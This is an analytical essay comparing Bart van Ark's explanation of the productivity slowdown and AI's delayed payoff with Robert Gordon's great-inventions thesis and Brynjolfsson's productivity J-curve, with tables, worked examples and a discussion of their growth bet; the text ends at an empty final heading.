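# Bart van Ark on productivity and AI, compared with Robert Gordon and Erik Brynjolfsson

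## Van Ark's explanation of slow productivity growth

Bart van Ark is a Dutch economist who measures productivity and compares it across countries and industries. He was chief economist of The Conference Board, a business research organisation in New York, from 2008 to 2020, and later moved to The Productivity Institute in Manchester. He argues that digital technology, including artificial intelligence (AI), raises productivity across a whole economy only when it spreads beyond a few leading firms and industries, and when other firms and industries change how they work.

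The American economists Robert Gordon and Erik Brynjolfsson offer well-known alternative explanations. In *Comments on Daniel Sichel's Review Article*, Gordon (2016) traces the rapid growth of 1920 to 1970 to the "Great Inventions" of the late nineteenth century, led by electricity and the internal combustion engine, and he thinks later inventions have not equalled them. Brynjolfsson, of Stanford University, argues that statistics first understate and later overstate the gains from a technology like AI, a pattern he and his coauthors call the productivity J-curve. By February 2026 he thought the upturn had begun, as Ma (2026) reported in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*.

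All three are trying to explain why productivity growth in rich countries slowed from the mid-2000s, even as firms there bought more and more digital technology. The economist Robert Solow made a similar observation in 1987, when he remarked that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Robert Inklaar (2026), in *Productiviteitswinst door AI op microniveau levert nog geen macrowonder op*, thinks this paradox is now repeating itself with AI.

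### The size of the slowdown

Van Ark and Fleming (2022), in *Will the Fourth Industrial Revolution deliver as promised?*, used The Conference Board's Total Economy Database to compare growth in labour productivity (output per hour worked) in 1991–2005 and 2006–2021. They describe the later period as almost two decades of slow growth across most advanced economies, including the United States, Europe and Japan. *Productivity & Innovation Competencies in the Midst of the Digital Transformation Age* (van Ark, de Vries and Erumban, 2019) gives exact figures for two similar periods.

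| Growth of output per hour, % a year | 1996–2006 | 2007–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.06 | 0.96 |
| European Union (19 countries) | 1.37 | 0.66 |
| United Kingdom | 1.73 | 0.23 |

These differences compound. Output per hour doubles in about 34 years at 2.06 percent annual growth, about 73 years at 0.96 percent, and about 300 years at the later British rate. Syverson (2026), in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, gives a higher US figure for the 2010s, about 1.5 percent a year, but that too is roughly half the rate of the 1995–2004 boom.

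To check whether the 2008 financial crisis explained the slowdown, van Ark and colleagues also compared 2003–2007 with 2013–2017, leaving out the years between. US productivity growth still fell, from 1.71 to 0.57 percent a year. EU growth fell less, from 1.17 to 0.87 percent.

Economists usually go on to ask how much of the growth in output comes from using more labour and capital. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part that growth in measured labour and capital does not explain. Suppose that in one year an economy's output grows by 3 percent, its hours worked by 1 percent and its capital by 4 percent. Workers receive 70 percent of national income and the owners of capital 30 percent, and economists use those shares as weights:

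- growth of inputs: 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 1.9 percent
- growth of TFP: 3 − 1.9 = 1.1 percent

Labour productivity in this economy grew by 2 percent (3 minus 1). Of that, 0.9 points came from giving each worker more capital and the other 1.1 points from TFP. Economists calculate TFP as a remainder rather than observing it directly, so any mistake in measuring output or capital distorts it. Intangible capital is a particular concern because much of it is hard to measure. It consists of lasting assets without physical form, such as software, research, training and redesigned business processes.

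### Installation and deployment

Van Ark starts from the idea that digital technology is a general purpose technology (GPT), meaning one that spreads to most sectors, keeps improving and prompts further innovation, as electricity did. Such technologies take time to raise productivity because much of their value depends on that further innovation.

In *The Productivity Paradox of the New Digital Economy*, van Ark (2016) sought to explain why businesses in the United States, Britain and Germany were spending fast on mobile technology, ubiquitous internet access and cloud computing with no visible improvement in productivity growth. He calls this combination of technologies the New Digital Economy, and later extended the name to AI. His explanation draws on the economist Carlota Perez, who divides each technological revolution into two periods. In the installation phase, the technology is immature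 and only a few places gain from it. In the deployment phase, it has become cheap and widespread, and firms and institutions have reorganised around it. Van Ark placed the New Digital Economy in the installation phase.

Installation takes so long partly because firms go on using the capital of the previous era. Fleming (2021) makes this point in *Productivity Growth and Capital Deepening in the Fourth Industrial Revolution*, the source of much of the framework in the 2022 paper. In the United States in 2019, the average age of business structures was 23.3 years, compared with 7.0 for equipment and 4.4 for intellectual property. A firm may replace its software several times before it rebuilds premises laid out for the old way of working.

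The other part of van Ark's explanation is organisational. He distinguishes diffusion, the spread of a technology to more firms and industries, from absorption, the changes in skills, processes and management by which a firm turns an adopted technology into better performance. A retailer that subscribes to an AI service for forecasting demand adds to diffusion as soon as it signs up, but absorption comes later, when its buyers trust the forecasts, its warehouses hold less stock and its suppliers deliver on a new schedule. In 2019, van Ark and colleagues judged that digital technologies had diffused rapidly but that absorption had been "quite slow and uneven".

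Absorption also costs money before it earns any. A bank that moves its customers online has to keep its branches open for some years, running two systems for much the same customers. Its hours worked and capital rise while its output hardly changes, so its measured productivity falls. Managers have less attention for the existing business, and the new product may take sales from the old one. In a survey reported by McKinsey Quarterly, companies in the middle of a digital transformation said their own digital offerings had taken 17 percent of their core products' market share.

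Van Ark and colleagues think that in the decade before 2019, competition too rarely punished firms that never got through this. Interest rates were low, credit was growing and wages were rising slowly, so unproductive firms could survive on cheap loans and cheap workers. Joseph Schumpeter called the replacement of old firms and methods by new ones "creative destruction", and in their account the installation phase brings more creation than destruction. The surviving weak firms pull down average productivity and tie up workers whom better firms could employ. In the deployment phase, they lose out and their resources move to more productive firms.

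Van Ark describes the resulting pattern of growth in terms he took from the economist Arnold Harberger. Mushroom growth is productivity growth concentrated in a few industries, like mushrooms coming up here and there in a field. Yeasty growth spreads across the economy, as yeast raises a whole loaf. Harberger presented these in 1998 as competing views of how growth works in general, and he favoured the mushroom view. Fleming and van Ark added the idea that one follows the other, with mushroom growth during installation and yeasty growth during deployment. Much of the optimism in the account depends on this addition.

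### Electrification, and why Britain lagged

Van Ark and Fleming illustrate the sequence with electricity. In the late nineteenth century, the backers of rival electrical systems fought a "war of the currents", which ended in a power network and common standards. Firms then had to learn to use electricity. The most successful were large industrial companies that spent on research, hired and trained people, invested for the long term and adapted their organisation to the technology.

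Established British firms mostly did not do this. Van Ark and Fleming rely here on the historians William Lazonick and Alfred Chandler. Lazonick argued that it was rational for a British manufacturer of the period to keep earning from his existing plant, because he had low fixed costs, ready supplies, a market he knew and nearby competitors he understood. Owners and workers both protected this arrangement. It stopped working well when competition became global and the technology matured, because firms elsewhere that had also been behind, especially in Germany, Switzerland and the United States, used the chance to catch up. British business leaders failed to appreciate the returns the new technology offered. By the 1910s, the benefits were widespread in the countries that had changed.

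The comparison suits van Ark's purpose because manufacturers in all these countries could buy electrical equipment, but the organisation around it differed. However, van Ark and Fleming present a narrative history without productivity figures for the firms involved, and it offers little evidence of how long deployment should take. It also challenges the view that every economy eventually reaches the deployment stage, since it implies that a country can largely miss out on a technology even after it matures.

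A more recent parallel is the growth in output per hour between 1995 and 2025, which was 88 percent in the United States and 30 percent in the euro area, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Mind the Gap* (2026). Computers were on sale in both places, but *Mind the Gap* cites earlier research linking the widening gap to American firms' faster and more effective use of computers and software.

### The barriers

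Van Ark and Fleming list many obstacles to explain why this century's digital technology has not already gone through the same change.

Van Ark and his co-authors repeatedly point to skills, citing evidence that investment now depends far more on the availability of skilled workers than on the cost of physical capital. Management is a related problem. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that 40 percent of the variation in management practices was between plants of the same firm. If companies struggle to spread good practices among their own plants, it is not surprising that those practices spread slowly between companies.

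Van Ark and Fleming also point to market concentration. In many industries a few large firms have taken a growing share of sales, and mark-ups over cost have risen in the United States and Europe. They leave open whether this reflects weaker competition or the success of "superstar firms" that own most of the intangible capital. In either case, the laggards often lack the managers, staff and money to follow the leaders.

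The list again includes cheap credit, which could have encouraged investment after 2008 but also kept "zombie" firms alive and capital in the wrong places. Many institutions also still suit an economy of factories and machines. Following Jonathan Haskel and Stian Westlake, van Ark and Fleming want new arrangements for intellectual property, finance, competition and regulation, and to deal with the uneven spread of economic activity between places. For AI, they add shortages of data, computing power and talent to the list.

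They do not rank these barriers or estimate how much each one slows growth. They also mention two rival explanations of the slowdown, slower innovation and weak demand after the financial crisis, and rule out neither. The list of barriers is so long that at least one will nearly always remain.

### What would count against the argument?

That is a real difficulty, because anyone who predicts gains without giving a date can always answer "not yet". Van Ark has come close to announcing a productivity revival more than once. In a Financial Times opinion article, *We May be Missing the Productivity Revival in the Global Economy* (2018), he reported that growth in global output per worker had risen from 1.4 percent in 2016 to 2 percent in 2017 and might reach 2.3 percent in 2018. In October 2019 he and his colleagues hypothesised a "possible tipping point", in a paper that also recorded a fall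 in the growth of EU output per hour from 1.3 percent in 2017 to 0.7 percent in 2018. Van Ark, de Vries and Erumban (2021), in *How not to miss a productivity revival once again*, speculated that the potential for medium-term gains after COVID-19 was larger than in the previous 15 years. A year later van Ark and Fleming wrote that AI technologies had not yet entered the deployment phase and that the timing was highly uncertain. The revival he expected kept moving later. But it would be unfair to call these failed forecasts, because he hedged every time, warning in 2018, for example, that the uptick could be short-lived.

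Earlier technological revolutions do not show when the payoff will come either. Fleming estimates that it took about 80 years for steam and about 40 each for electricity and mass production. Van Ark and Fleming date the digital revolution from Intel's microprocessor in 1971. Together, these figures would put the digital payoff between 2011 and 2051, though neither paper draws this inference. Fleming says that four revolutions are very few data points and that he does not expect history to repeat.

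It is also unclear when the installation phase began. In 2019 van Ark and colleagues treated the whole computer era, including AI, as a single general-purpose technology because growth in computing power lay behind all of it. In 2022 van Ark and Fleming moved the internet, mobile devices and the cloud into an "Old Digital Economy" and reserved "New" for AI based on deep learning. They do not say that this change starts a new installation phase. But if every wave of technology gets its own, the expected productivity gains could be postponed indefinitely.

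What rescues the argument from being empty is that van Ark and his coauthors name signs of deployment other than faster growth itself.

| | Installation phase | Deployment phase |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the technology | limited and skewed towards some firms | cheap and widespread |
| Productivity gains | a few industries and firms | most of the economy |
| Weak firms | survive | lose out to better ones |
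| Capital stock | ageing | renewed |
| Labour | its share of income falls | new tasks raise demand for it |

Some of these are easy to check. Fleming calculates that the average age of US business capital rose from 13.8 years in 1986 to 16.3 in 2019. That rise is consistent with the installation phase, while a sustained fall would be consistent with deployment. Van Ark's industry data can show how much of the economy has rising productivity.

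Van Ark does not say what would refute his explanation, but two possible tests follow from the table. The explanation would be wrong if growth across most industries were still near 1 percent a decade after digital technology had become cheap and nearly universal, firms had retrained their staff and redesigned their processes, and weak competitors had closed. It would also be in doubt if strong growth returned but stayed within the few industries that make digital goods, because he expects growth to shift from a few industries ("mushrooms") to most of them ("yeast"). Both tests require measuring absorption separately from productivity, since the explanation is circular if poor productivity is the only evidence of poor absorption.

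Van Ark and Fleming's main evidence that AI had not reached deployment was that just 6.6 percent of US firms used it in 2017. Inklaar cites a 2026 survey of about 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia in which nearly 70 percent of firms used AI. The two surveys are not strictly comparable, but the gap is too large for that to matter much. More than 80 percent of the firms in the later survey reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. This is what we would expect to see if AI had diffused without being absorbed, but also if its economic effects were modest.

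Economists disagree about whether AI's productivity gains are already visible in the wider economy. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, saw signs of them in upwardly revised aggregate data in March 2026, while Syverson, writing for the Economic Innovation Group, thought it too early to be certain of any economy-wide effect. The research paper behind the St. Louis Fed article, also called *Mind the Gap*, reports that industries with higher AI adoption have recently had faster productivity growth. The paper does not establish that AI caused the faster growth, and fast-growing industries may instead have adopted AI sooner.

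## Gordon's great inventions and van Ark's answer

Robert Gordon's explanation of the slowdown is simpler because it involves no delayed payoff. He argues that the United States had used up most of the potential of the great inventions by about 1970, and that computers have been too weak a substitute. He made the case briefly in *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?* (2012) and at length in his book *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016).

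### Inventions that could happen only once

Gordon doubts the assumption, held by most economists since the 1950s, that growth continues indefinitely. Output per person in Britain grew by only about 0.2 percent a year between 1300 and 1700, so the rapid growth of the past 250 years could be a single episode.

In his account, three bursts of invention drove that episode. The first, from 1750 to 1830, produced steam engines, cotton spinning and railways. The second and most important, from 1870 to 1900, produced electricity, the internal combustion engine, running water with indoor plumbing, new chemicals, the telephone and motion pictures. Air conditioning, supermarkets and interstate highways grew out of these and kept productivity rising until about 1970. The third, the digital revolution, began around 1960, when companies first used computers commercially.

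Many of the gains from the inventions of 1870–1900 could happen only once. Travel sped up from the pace of a horse to that of the Boeing 707 in 1958, and Gordon notes that airliners now fly slightly slower, to save fuel. The United States went from 75 percent rural to 80 percent urban. In 1885 the average North Carolina housewife walked 148 miles a year carrying 35 tons of water, and once a family had a tap, no later invention could save them that labour again. After 1970 only smaller improvements remained, such as regional jets and suburban ring roads.

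Gordon matches this history to the growth of output per hour in the whole US economy.

| Period | Growth, % a year | Gordon's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1891–1972 | 2.3 | the great inventions and their offshoots |
| 1972–1996 | 1.4 | the offshoots run out |
| 1996–2004 | 2.5 | the internet and e-commerce |
| 2004–2012 | 1.3 | the internet's gains fade |

TFP growth fell further. In his comments on Daniel Sichel's review of the book, Gordon writes that since 1970 it has averaged about a third of its 1920–1970 rate.

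He also estimates how much of the lost productivity computers recovered. If output per hour had kept to its 1972–1996 trend, an hour's work in 2012 would have produced $49.60 in 2005 prices. It actually produced $53.90, and Gordon credits the internet revival with the extra $4.30. On the 1948–1972 trend, it would have produced $83.20. The revival therefore made up $4.30 of the $33.60 gap between the two trends, or about 13 percent. The result depends heavily on the choice of baseline. *Which Productivity Puzzle?*, an article from the Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET), objects that the 15 years to 1972 were a one-off.

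Gordon thinks computers did little for productivity because they replaced a narrow range of work, much of it clerical, and did so early. Since 2000, he argues, inventors have concentrated on entertainment and communication devices, which give people new things to consume but save little labour. He illustrates this by asking audiences to choose between two packages. One has running water, indoor toilets and the electronics of 2002. The other has every later device but no plumbing. Audiences laugh because the choice is so easy. But the test is weak, since it compares ten years of gadgets with a necessity and measures how much people would mind losing something, not how much it adds to output per hour.

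The phrase "the great inventions are behind us" only partly describes Gordon's view. He warns against predicting the end of innovation, recalling that Western Union dismissed the telephone in 1876 as having too many shortcomings. He expects future technological change to be "evolutionary rather than revolutionary". According to *The coming productivity growth* (2021), he conceded that faster digitisation during the pandemic would probably help productivity a little, but he bet Brynjolfsson that US growth in the 2020s would not average more than 1.8 percent a year. Both came before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

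### The headwinds

In a separate part of his argument, on living standards, Gordon supposes, generously in his own view, that innovation keeps output per person growing at 1.8 percent a year, as it did in 1987–2007. He then subtracts the effects of six "headwinds".

| Headwind | What it mainly reduces | Growth left, % a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ageing | hours worked per person | 1.6 |
| Stalled education | skills of the workforce | 1.4 |
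| Inequality | the share going to the bottom 99 percent | 0.9 |
| Globalisation | wages in the middle | 0.7 |
| Energy and environment | income left after energy taxes | 0.5 |
| Household and government debt | income left to spend | 0.2 |

The last figure, 0.2 percent, is growth in consumption per person for the bottom 99 percent. Gordon chose it for "shock value", to match growth in Britain before 1700, and says the particular numbers do not matter. His largest deduction is for inequality. Between 1993 and 2008, average real household income grew by 1.3 percent a year, but for the bottom 99 percent it grew by 0.75 percent.

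Most of these headwinds do not explain slow productivity growth. If more people retire, output per person falls even when each remaining worker produces as much as before, and debt repayments reduce what households can spend without making anyone less productive. Stalled education is the clearest exception. In *Why Has Economic Growth Slowed When Innovation Appears to be Accelerating?*, Gordon (2018) found that US economic growth fell from 3.2 percent a year in 1970–2006 to 1.4 percent in 2006–2016, and that weaker productivity growth accounted for only half of this. A reader could therefore accept that every headwind is real and still agree with van Ark about digital technology.

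### How much van Ark accepts

Issue 31 of the *International Productivity Monitor* contains both van Ark's article on the New Digital Economy and a symposium on Gordon's book (Sharpe 2016, *IPM Issue 31 Editor's Overview*). But van Ark's later work does not engage with Gordon's pessimism. Van Ark and Fleming cite the book once, on how the benefits of electrification spread around the world. When they mention slowing innovation as a possible cause of weak productivity, they cite Tyler Cowen and Nicholas Bloom instead. RePEc's possibly incomplete reference list for the 2021 paper by van Ark and colleagues includes nothing by Gordon. Most of the contrast between the two men is therefore an inference from comparing their texts.

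Gordon and van Ark agree that the slowdown is real and that it began before the financial crisis. Gordon dates it to 2004, and van Ark and colleagues date it to around 2005 in the United States. Gordon's account covers only the United States, but he suggests that when the leading economy slows, other countries may have fewer new methods to copy.

Like Gordon, van Ark accepts that electricity transformed the economy and is wary of excitement about AI. In his 2018 Financial Times article, he wrote that talk of driverless cars, robots and AI easily leads people to exaggerate the effect on the whole economy. Two years earlier, he had not expected large aggregate gains from the New Digital Economy "any time soon". His short-term outlook was then almost the same as Gordon's, so the slow growth of the following years could not show which of them was right.

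Van Ark partly agrees with Gordon about the headwinds. In his 2018 article, he names weak population growth and an ageing workforce as risks, and he goes further than Gordon by calling them bad for productivity growth itself. His concern about scarce skills is close to Gordon's about education. The two seem to differ in outlook on inequality and climate change. Gordon subtracts inequality and the cost of dealing with climate change from future growth. Van Ark and Fleming expect a successful deployment phase to make incomes more equal eventually, and they see the move to net-zero emissions as an opportunity to speed up the digital transformation.

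One can accept Gordon's history without accepting his forecast. Sichel (2016), in *Two Books for the Price of One*, calls the historical part of Gordon's book extraordinary and the part about the future more speculative, and he sees "plenty of room for optimism". Van Ark appears to hold a similar view, though this too is an inference.

### Could the slowdown be a measurement error?

Neither explanation would be needed if productivity growth had not really slowed. There is reason to suspect that it hasn't, because digital technology changes products quickly and often makes them free.

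Statisticians calculate real output by adjusting spending for inflation, and they can miss growth in two ways. Services such as Wikipedia cost users nothing, so much of their value never enters the figures. Measured inflation can also be too high, because the US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates the prices of new products from those of comparable products already on sale, even when the new product offers better value. For example, if spending rises by 4 percent and measured inflation is 2 percent, measured real growth is 2 percent. But if true inflation is only 1.5 percent, real growth is 2.5 percent.

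Van Ark accepts some of this. According to a summary of his 2016 article on the economics blog Conversable Economist, he thinks official statistics understate real output growth in information and communications technology. However, such an error explains a slowdown only if it has become larger. If statisticians had missed half a percentage point of growth every year since 1990, they would have underestimated growth throughout but measured the slowdown correctly.

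The available estimates of mismeasured output are too small to resolve the puzzle. INET cites work by Brynjolfsson and Joohee Oh that put the missing output from free digital services at about $30 billion, less than 0.2 percent of an $18 trillion economy. Philippe Aghion and colleagues found a larger error in the pricing of new products, but it accounts for only 0.28 percentage points, or 16 percent, of the 1.75-point decline in growth between 1996–2005 and 2006–2013. These estimates do not cover investment in intangible capital, which is the basis of Brynjolfsson's J-curve.

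### Is the main payoff over?

Gordon and van Ark disagree about what the end of the 1996–2004 surge means. Gordon takes it as a sign that the largest gains from computers were over. The inventions of 1870–1900 supported fast growth for 81 years, compared with eight for the digital revolution. Van Ark placed digital technology in its installation phase, which implies that most of the gains were still to come. In their 2021 paper, van Ark and colleagues named time lags as the most important reason productivity gains were slow to appear.

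His 2016 article, as quoted by Conversable Economist, gives some evidence that firms were still far from fully adopting digital technology. It cites a survey of more than 550 companies about "big data" analytics. In 2015, only 28 percent of those in North America and 16 percent of those in Europe had made it part of their business processes, and about half of all the companies had not started any such project.

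Gordon's best reply is that computers have already had decades to spread. General Motors introduced an industrial robot in 1961. Airlines had computerised reservations in the 1970s, shops and banks were adopting bar-code scanners and cash machines by 1980, and personal computers reached offices soon afterwards. The shift to the web and e-commerce was largely complete by 2005. In van Ark's terms, many of these changes were absorption as well as diffusion, because they went well beyond buying equipment. Car dealers, for example, replaced paper catalogues with electronic ordering, and professors began typing their own papers as departmental secretaries disappeared.

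Van Ark's own figures support Gordon here. Van Ark and colleagues attribute 1.14 percentage points of the 2.06 percent annual growth in US output per hour in 1996–2006 to industries that used digital technology intensively, compared with 0.55 points to those that produced it. Gains that large among users look more like deployment than installation, which suggests that the payoff van Ark was still waiting for had at least partly arrived.

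He could answer that those gains came from personal computers and the early internet, and that cloud computing and AI require another round of reorganisation. He does divide the two periods at 2007. But if the whole computer era is one general purpose technology, as he and his colleagues held in 2019, he needs to explain why its deployment seemed to start and then stop. If AI is a new general purpose technology, the earlier surge is weak evidence of how large its gains will be.

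The history of electricity gives van Ark firmer support. INET, which answers Gordon by name, points out that by Gordon's own count the steam and electrical revolutions each took about 100 years to have their full effect, while he declared the digital one largely over after about 50. It also cites Syverson's finding that US productivity growth paused between 1924 and 1932, while utilities were building out the electricity grid. Manufacturing productivity then accelerated sharply during the Great Depression, although an observer in 1932 could have concluded that the gains from electricity were over.

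Gordon's data contain a similar episode, the slow growth of US output per person between 1906 and 1928. He calls it a puzzle because electricity, cars and running water were reaching American cities at the time, and he suggests that poor measurement may be responsible. A long installation phase would also explain the slow growth, though this is an inference from the two accounts together.

These precedents show that productivity growth can pick up again after a pause, but not that it will do so this time. Gordon argues that the improvements following the digital revolution's main inventions came much faster than those following electricity, which would leave less still to come. His case is weakest on AI, because he judges inventions largely by how much human labour they replace. The smartphone did badly by that standard, but AI could do much better if it takes over a large share of office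 work. Gordon would then need another reason to expect small gains. A few years of strong productivity growth would not refute him, however, because his account already includes a revival that faded after eight years.

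## Brynjolfsson's J-curve and AI forecasts, and van Ark's response

Brynjolfsson and van Ark both expect a technology like AI to raise productivity only after a delay. Brynjolfsson also argues that while firms reorganise around a new technology, they are building something valuable that the national accounts leave out, so some of the weakness in measured growth is an accounting error.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019) presented an early version of the idea in their chapter *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*. They considered four reasons why productivity figures might be poor despite exciting technology. The hopes for the technology might be false. Statisticians might be missing the gains. A few firms might be capturing the gains while others waste resources competing for them, as can happen in online advertising and automated trading. The fourth reason, which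 they preferred, was that firms might need time to reorganise.

They doubted that mismeasurement was the main cause, but they were thinking mostly of cheap or free consumer services. Their J-curve concerns the mismeasurement of investment inside firms, so it is consistent with that doubt.

### How the J-curve works

Suppose a company pays employees to redesign its organisation so that it can use AI well. Statisticians would count an office building put up by the same employees as output, but they do not count the improved organisation. The accounts therefore record the employees' hours and wages but no product, and measured productivity falls. Later, the new organisation helps the company produce more. Because statisticians do not count it as capital, they attribute the extra output to TFP.

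Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, built this into a model of growth accounting. In simplified form:

**measured TFP growth = true TFP growth − ΔN/Y + r × ΔU/Y**

Y is measured output, N is the year's uncounted investment in intangible capital, and U is the stock of such capital firms have already built. Δ means the change since the previous year, and r is the amount that one unit of intangible capital adds to a year's output.

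Early on, N rises quickly while U is still small, so measured growth is too low. Later, N levels off but U is still growing, so measured growth is too high. N lowers measured growth only when it rises from year to year, however large it is.

An invented example shows both errors. An economy can produce 100 units, with constant hours worked and measured capital. In year 1 a new technology raises its capacity to 102, but firms put 2 units' worth of work into retraining and redesign. In year 2 the new processes raise capacity to 103, and firms again invest 2 units.

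| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 100 | 102 | 103 |
| Uncounted investment | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Measured output | 100 | 100 | 101 |
| Measured TFP growth | – | 0% | 1% |
| True TFP growth | – | 2% | 0% |

Statisticians report no progress in the year the technology arrives. The next year they report 1 percent growth, although no new technology arrived that year and the gain came from intangible capital built the year before.

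If firms in this example stopped investing in year 3 and capacity rose to 104, measured output would jump from 101 to 104, or about 3 percent. Two of those three units would come only from people returning to ordinary production after redesigning work.

The later error distorts labour productivity less than it distorts TFP. In year 2 an hour of work does yield more than before, and the error is to credit this gain to TFP instead of to capital. Most of the recent American figures discussed below are for labour productivity, so any gains from better processes in them are real.

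Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that counting the intangibles that accompany computer hardware and software would raise the level of US TFP at the end of 2017 by 15.9 percent. They inferred the size of these intangibles from share prices, because investors value a firm's computer capital at more than it cost. But share prices can also be high because a firm has market power or investors are too optimistic.

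A 15.9 percent correction to the level of productivity is large, but like any other measurement error, it explains the slowdown only if it grew faster after 2005 than before. If it had built up evenly over 30 years, for instance, it would have added about half a percentage point to annual growth both before and after 2005.

### Delay and mismeasurement

Van Ark and Brynjolfsson start from much the same facts. The 2019 chapter illustrates the slowdown with the Total Economy Database, which van Ark also uses. In their 2019 paper, van Ark and colleagues quote with approval the argument by Brynjolfsson and his coauthors that AI will not have its full effect until firms have developed waves of complementary innovations, and that the costs of adjustment "can be modeled as a kind of intangible capital".

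Van Ark and his colleagues use the passage to support their point that absorption has been slow. They do not argue there that official figures understate growth. The difference is easy to miss because slow absorption and understated growth would both produce weak productivity figures followed by better ones.

Two imaginary insurers, Ashdown and Birch, illustrate the difference. Each spends £10 million on an AI system for handling claims and on the staff time to introduce it. Ashdown's employees still check every claim by hand, so the money has achieved nothing yet. Birch has rebuilt its process and will handle twice as many claims next year. This year the two firms report identical costs and output. Counting intangible capital would raise Birch's measured productivity, because Birch has built an asset, but it would not raise Ashdown's, which is low because the spending has produced nothing.

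Ashdown has van Ark's problem of slow absorption, and Birch is in the dip of the J-curve. Real firms will often be in both positions at once. A bank moving online, for example, gets no lasting benefit from keeping branches open, but its retrained staff and new procedures are an asset that its accounts don't record.

It is hard to tell from aggregate data whether low productivity reflects a real learning period or uncounted investment. Van Ark and colleagues cite research by Liao and coauthors, who found that investment in information technology contributed to technological progress, but only after a period of lower productivity. Either explanation would produce that pattern. The distinction matters because an economy with uncounted investment has already paid for its future gains, whereas one that is still learning has to find better managers, train its workers or let weak firms close.

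### Is AI a new revolution?

The disagreement about AI itself is clearer. The 2019 chapter calls machine learning a fundamental change from the first wave of computerisation, when programmers wrote down human knowledge step by step. A machine-learning system instead works out the relevant relationships from large sets of examples.

Van Ark and colleagues accept that the target of automation has moved from physical power to routine office work and then to human intelligence, but they still treat AI as part of one long computing revolution.

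If Brynjolfsson is right, AI should bring its own J-curve, with a new dip and recovery. Van Ark's account implies that AI may partly replace the fading gains from older software, and that growth could stay where it is even while AI works well. This implication is an inference, since van Ark and his colleagues do not spell it out.

They also repeat van Ark's 2018 warning against exaggerating the effect of striking local gains from AI on the whole economy. But in the same passage they see rising spending on digital services and higher pay for skilled workers as good signs for broader gains.

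### The 2023 forecast

The warning applies directly to the forecast in *Machines of mind*, a Brookings Institution essay by Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek (2023), because the forecast scales up from particular jobs to the economy. The essay cites a study in which call-centre workers became 14 percent more productive with a generative AI assistant, and the least experienced gained more than 30 percent. In other studies, people could write or code up to twice as fast with AI.

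The essay uses Hulten's theorem to estimate how productivity gains in individual jobs affect the whole economy. According to the theorem, in competitive markets a sector's productivity gain raises total productivity in proportion to the sector's size. If AI makes cognitive workers 30 percent more productive over a decade or two, and cognitive work makes up 60 percent of the economy, total productivity rises by 0.3 × 0.6, or 18 percent.

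The essay also argues that AI should speed up innovation, because the scientists and managers who discover and introduce new methods are cognitive workers too. In the essay's example, making this work 20 percent more productive raises annual productivity growth from 2 to 2.4 percent.

The essay's chart is based on a much larger increase than this, one extra percentage point of growth every year. The table shows how much the results depend on the size of that increase. The figures are calculated from the essay's assumptions, except in the third row, which applies the essay's 20 percent example to the 1.5 percent baseline.

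| Assumption | Rise in output per hour over 20 years |
|---|---|
| Baseline growth of 1.5% a year | 35% |
| Baseline plus an 18% gain in level | 59% |
| The same, with growth a fifth faster (1.8%) | 69% |
| The same, with growth a full point faster (2.5%) | 93% |

The equally important 30 percent figure is an average for all cognitive workers, including those in firms that adopt AI late or use it badly. In the call-centre study, only the least experienced workers gained that much. By van Ark's reasoning, the average should be well below what researchers find in firms that chose to try AI and used it successfully. This too is an inference, since he did not raise this objection to the essay himself.

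In a Twitter post on 14 May 2023, four days after the Brookings essay appeared, van Ark (2023) accepted "all good points of caution" in an Economist article about AI and productivity, but called the essay "excellent" and worth reading on how to think about the subject. He also described a productivity chart as "key".

Much of the essay is close to van Ark's position, though his praise does not commit him to an 18 percent gain. Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek write that AI has to spread through the economy before the gains appear, that smaller businesses may lack the skills to use it, and that training is essential. They are more hopeful than van Ark about how quickly AI will spread. Firms can introduce it as software over the internet, and employees can use it in ordinary language. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. In van Ark's terms, most of this is about diffusion, though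 a tool that needs no special commands should also make absorption easier.

The essay also describes a measurement problem separate from the J-curve. Statisticians sometimes assume that knowledge workers' output rises in line with their hours. Under that assumption, an economist who uses AI to write twice as many reports in the same time adds nothing to measured productivity, even in the long run.

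### The bet with Gordon

Brynjolfsson had already bet Gordon that US private nonfarm business productivity growth would average over 1.8 percent a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. They registered the bet on the website Long Bets, and McAfee (2026) quotes its terms in *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*. The loser gives $400 to charities chosen by GiveWell, which assesses charities. Brynjolfsson told Marketplace (*Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom*, 2025) that it was "more of a reputational bet".

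Gordon objected that 1.8 percent was out of line with the historical record, and pointed out that growth had averaged only 1.1 percent in the 2010s. The target looks less demanding on Syverson's more recent figure of about 1.5 percent for that decade, because growth would have to rise by a fifth instead of by more than 60 percent.

Like van Ark, Brynjolfsson saw a revival too early, on evidence that did not hold up well. According to *The coming productivity growth*, he and Georgios Petropoulos argued in 2021 that that year's first-quarter growth of 5.4 percent was "not just a blip". In an August 2026 paper for the Economic Innovation Group, Syverson, one of the J-curve's three authors, says the pandemic surge was probably mostly spurious. One reason is that the mix of workers changed. When restaurants close and software firms stay open, average output per hour rises even if nobody works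 any better.

Brynjolfsson's position has improved since then. Syverson finds that US labour productivity has grown by about 2.2 percent a year since mid-2022. If growth averaged 1.5 percent between early 2020 and mid-2022, as it did in the 2010s, and 2.2 percent from then until mid-2026, the average so far would be just under 2 percent. Brynjolfsson would then need about 1.5 percent a year for the rest of the period to win. If growth before mid-2022 averaged only 0.5 percent, he would need about 2.2 percent. These are rough estimates, not an official score. Fourteen forecasters gave him a 66 percent chance of winning on Metaculus' *Will Private Nonfarm business productivity growth average over 1.8 percent per year*.

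The bet is only about how fast productivity grows, so Brynjolfsson could win because of something other than AI. The result would also be a weak test of van Ark's explanation, which depends on how many industries share in the growth.

### Has the harvest begun?

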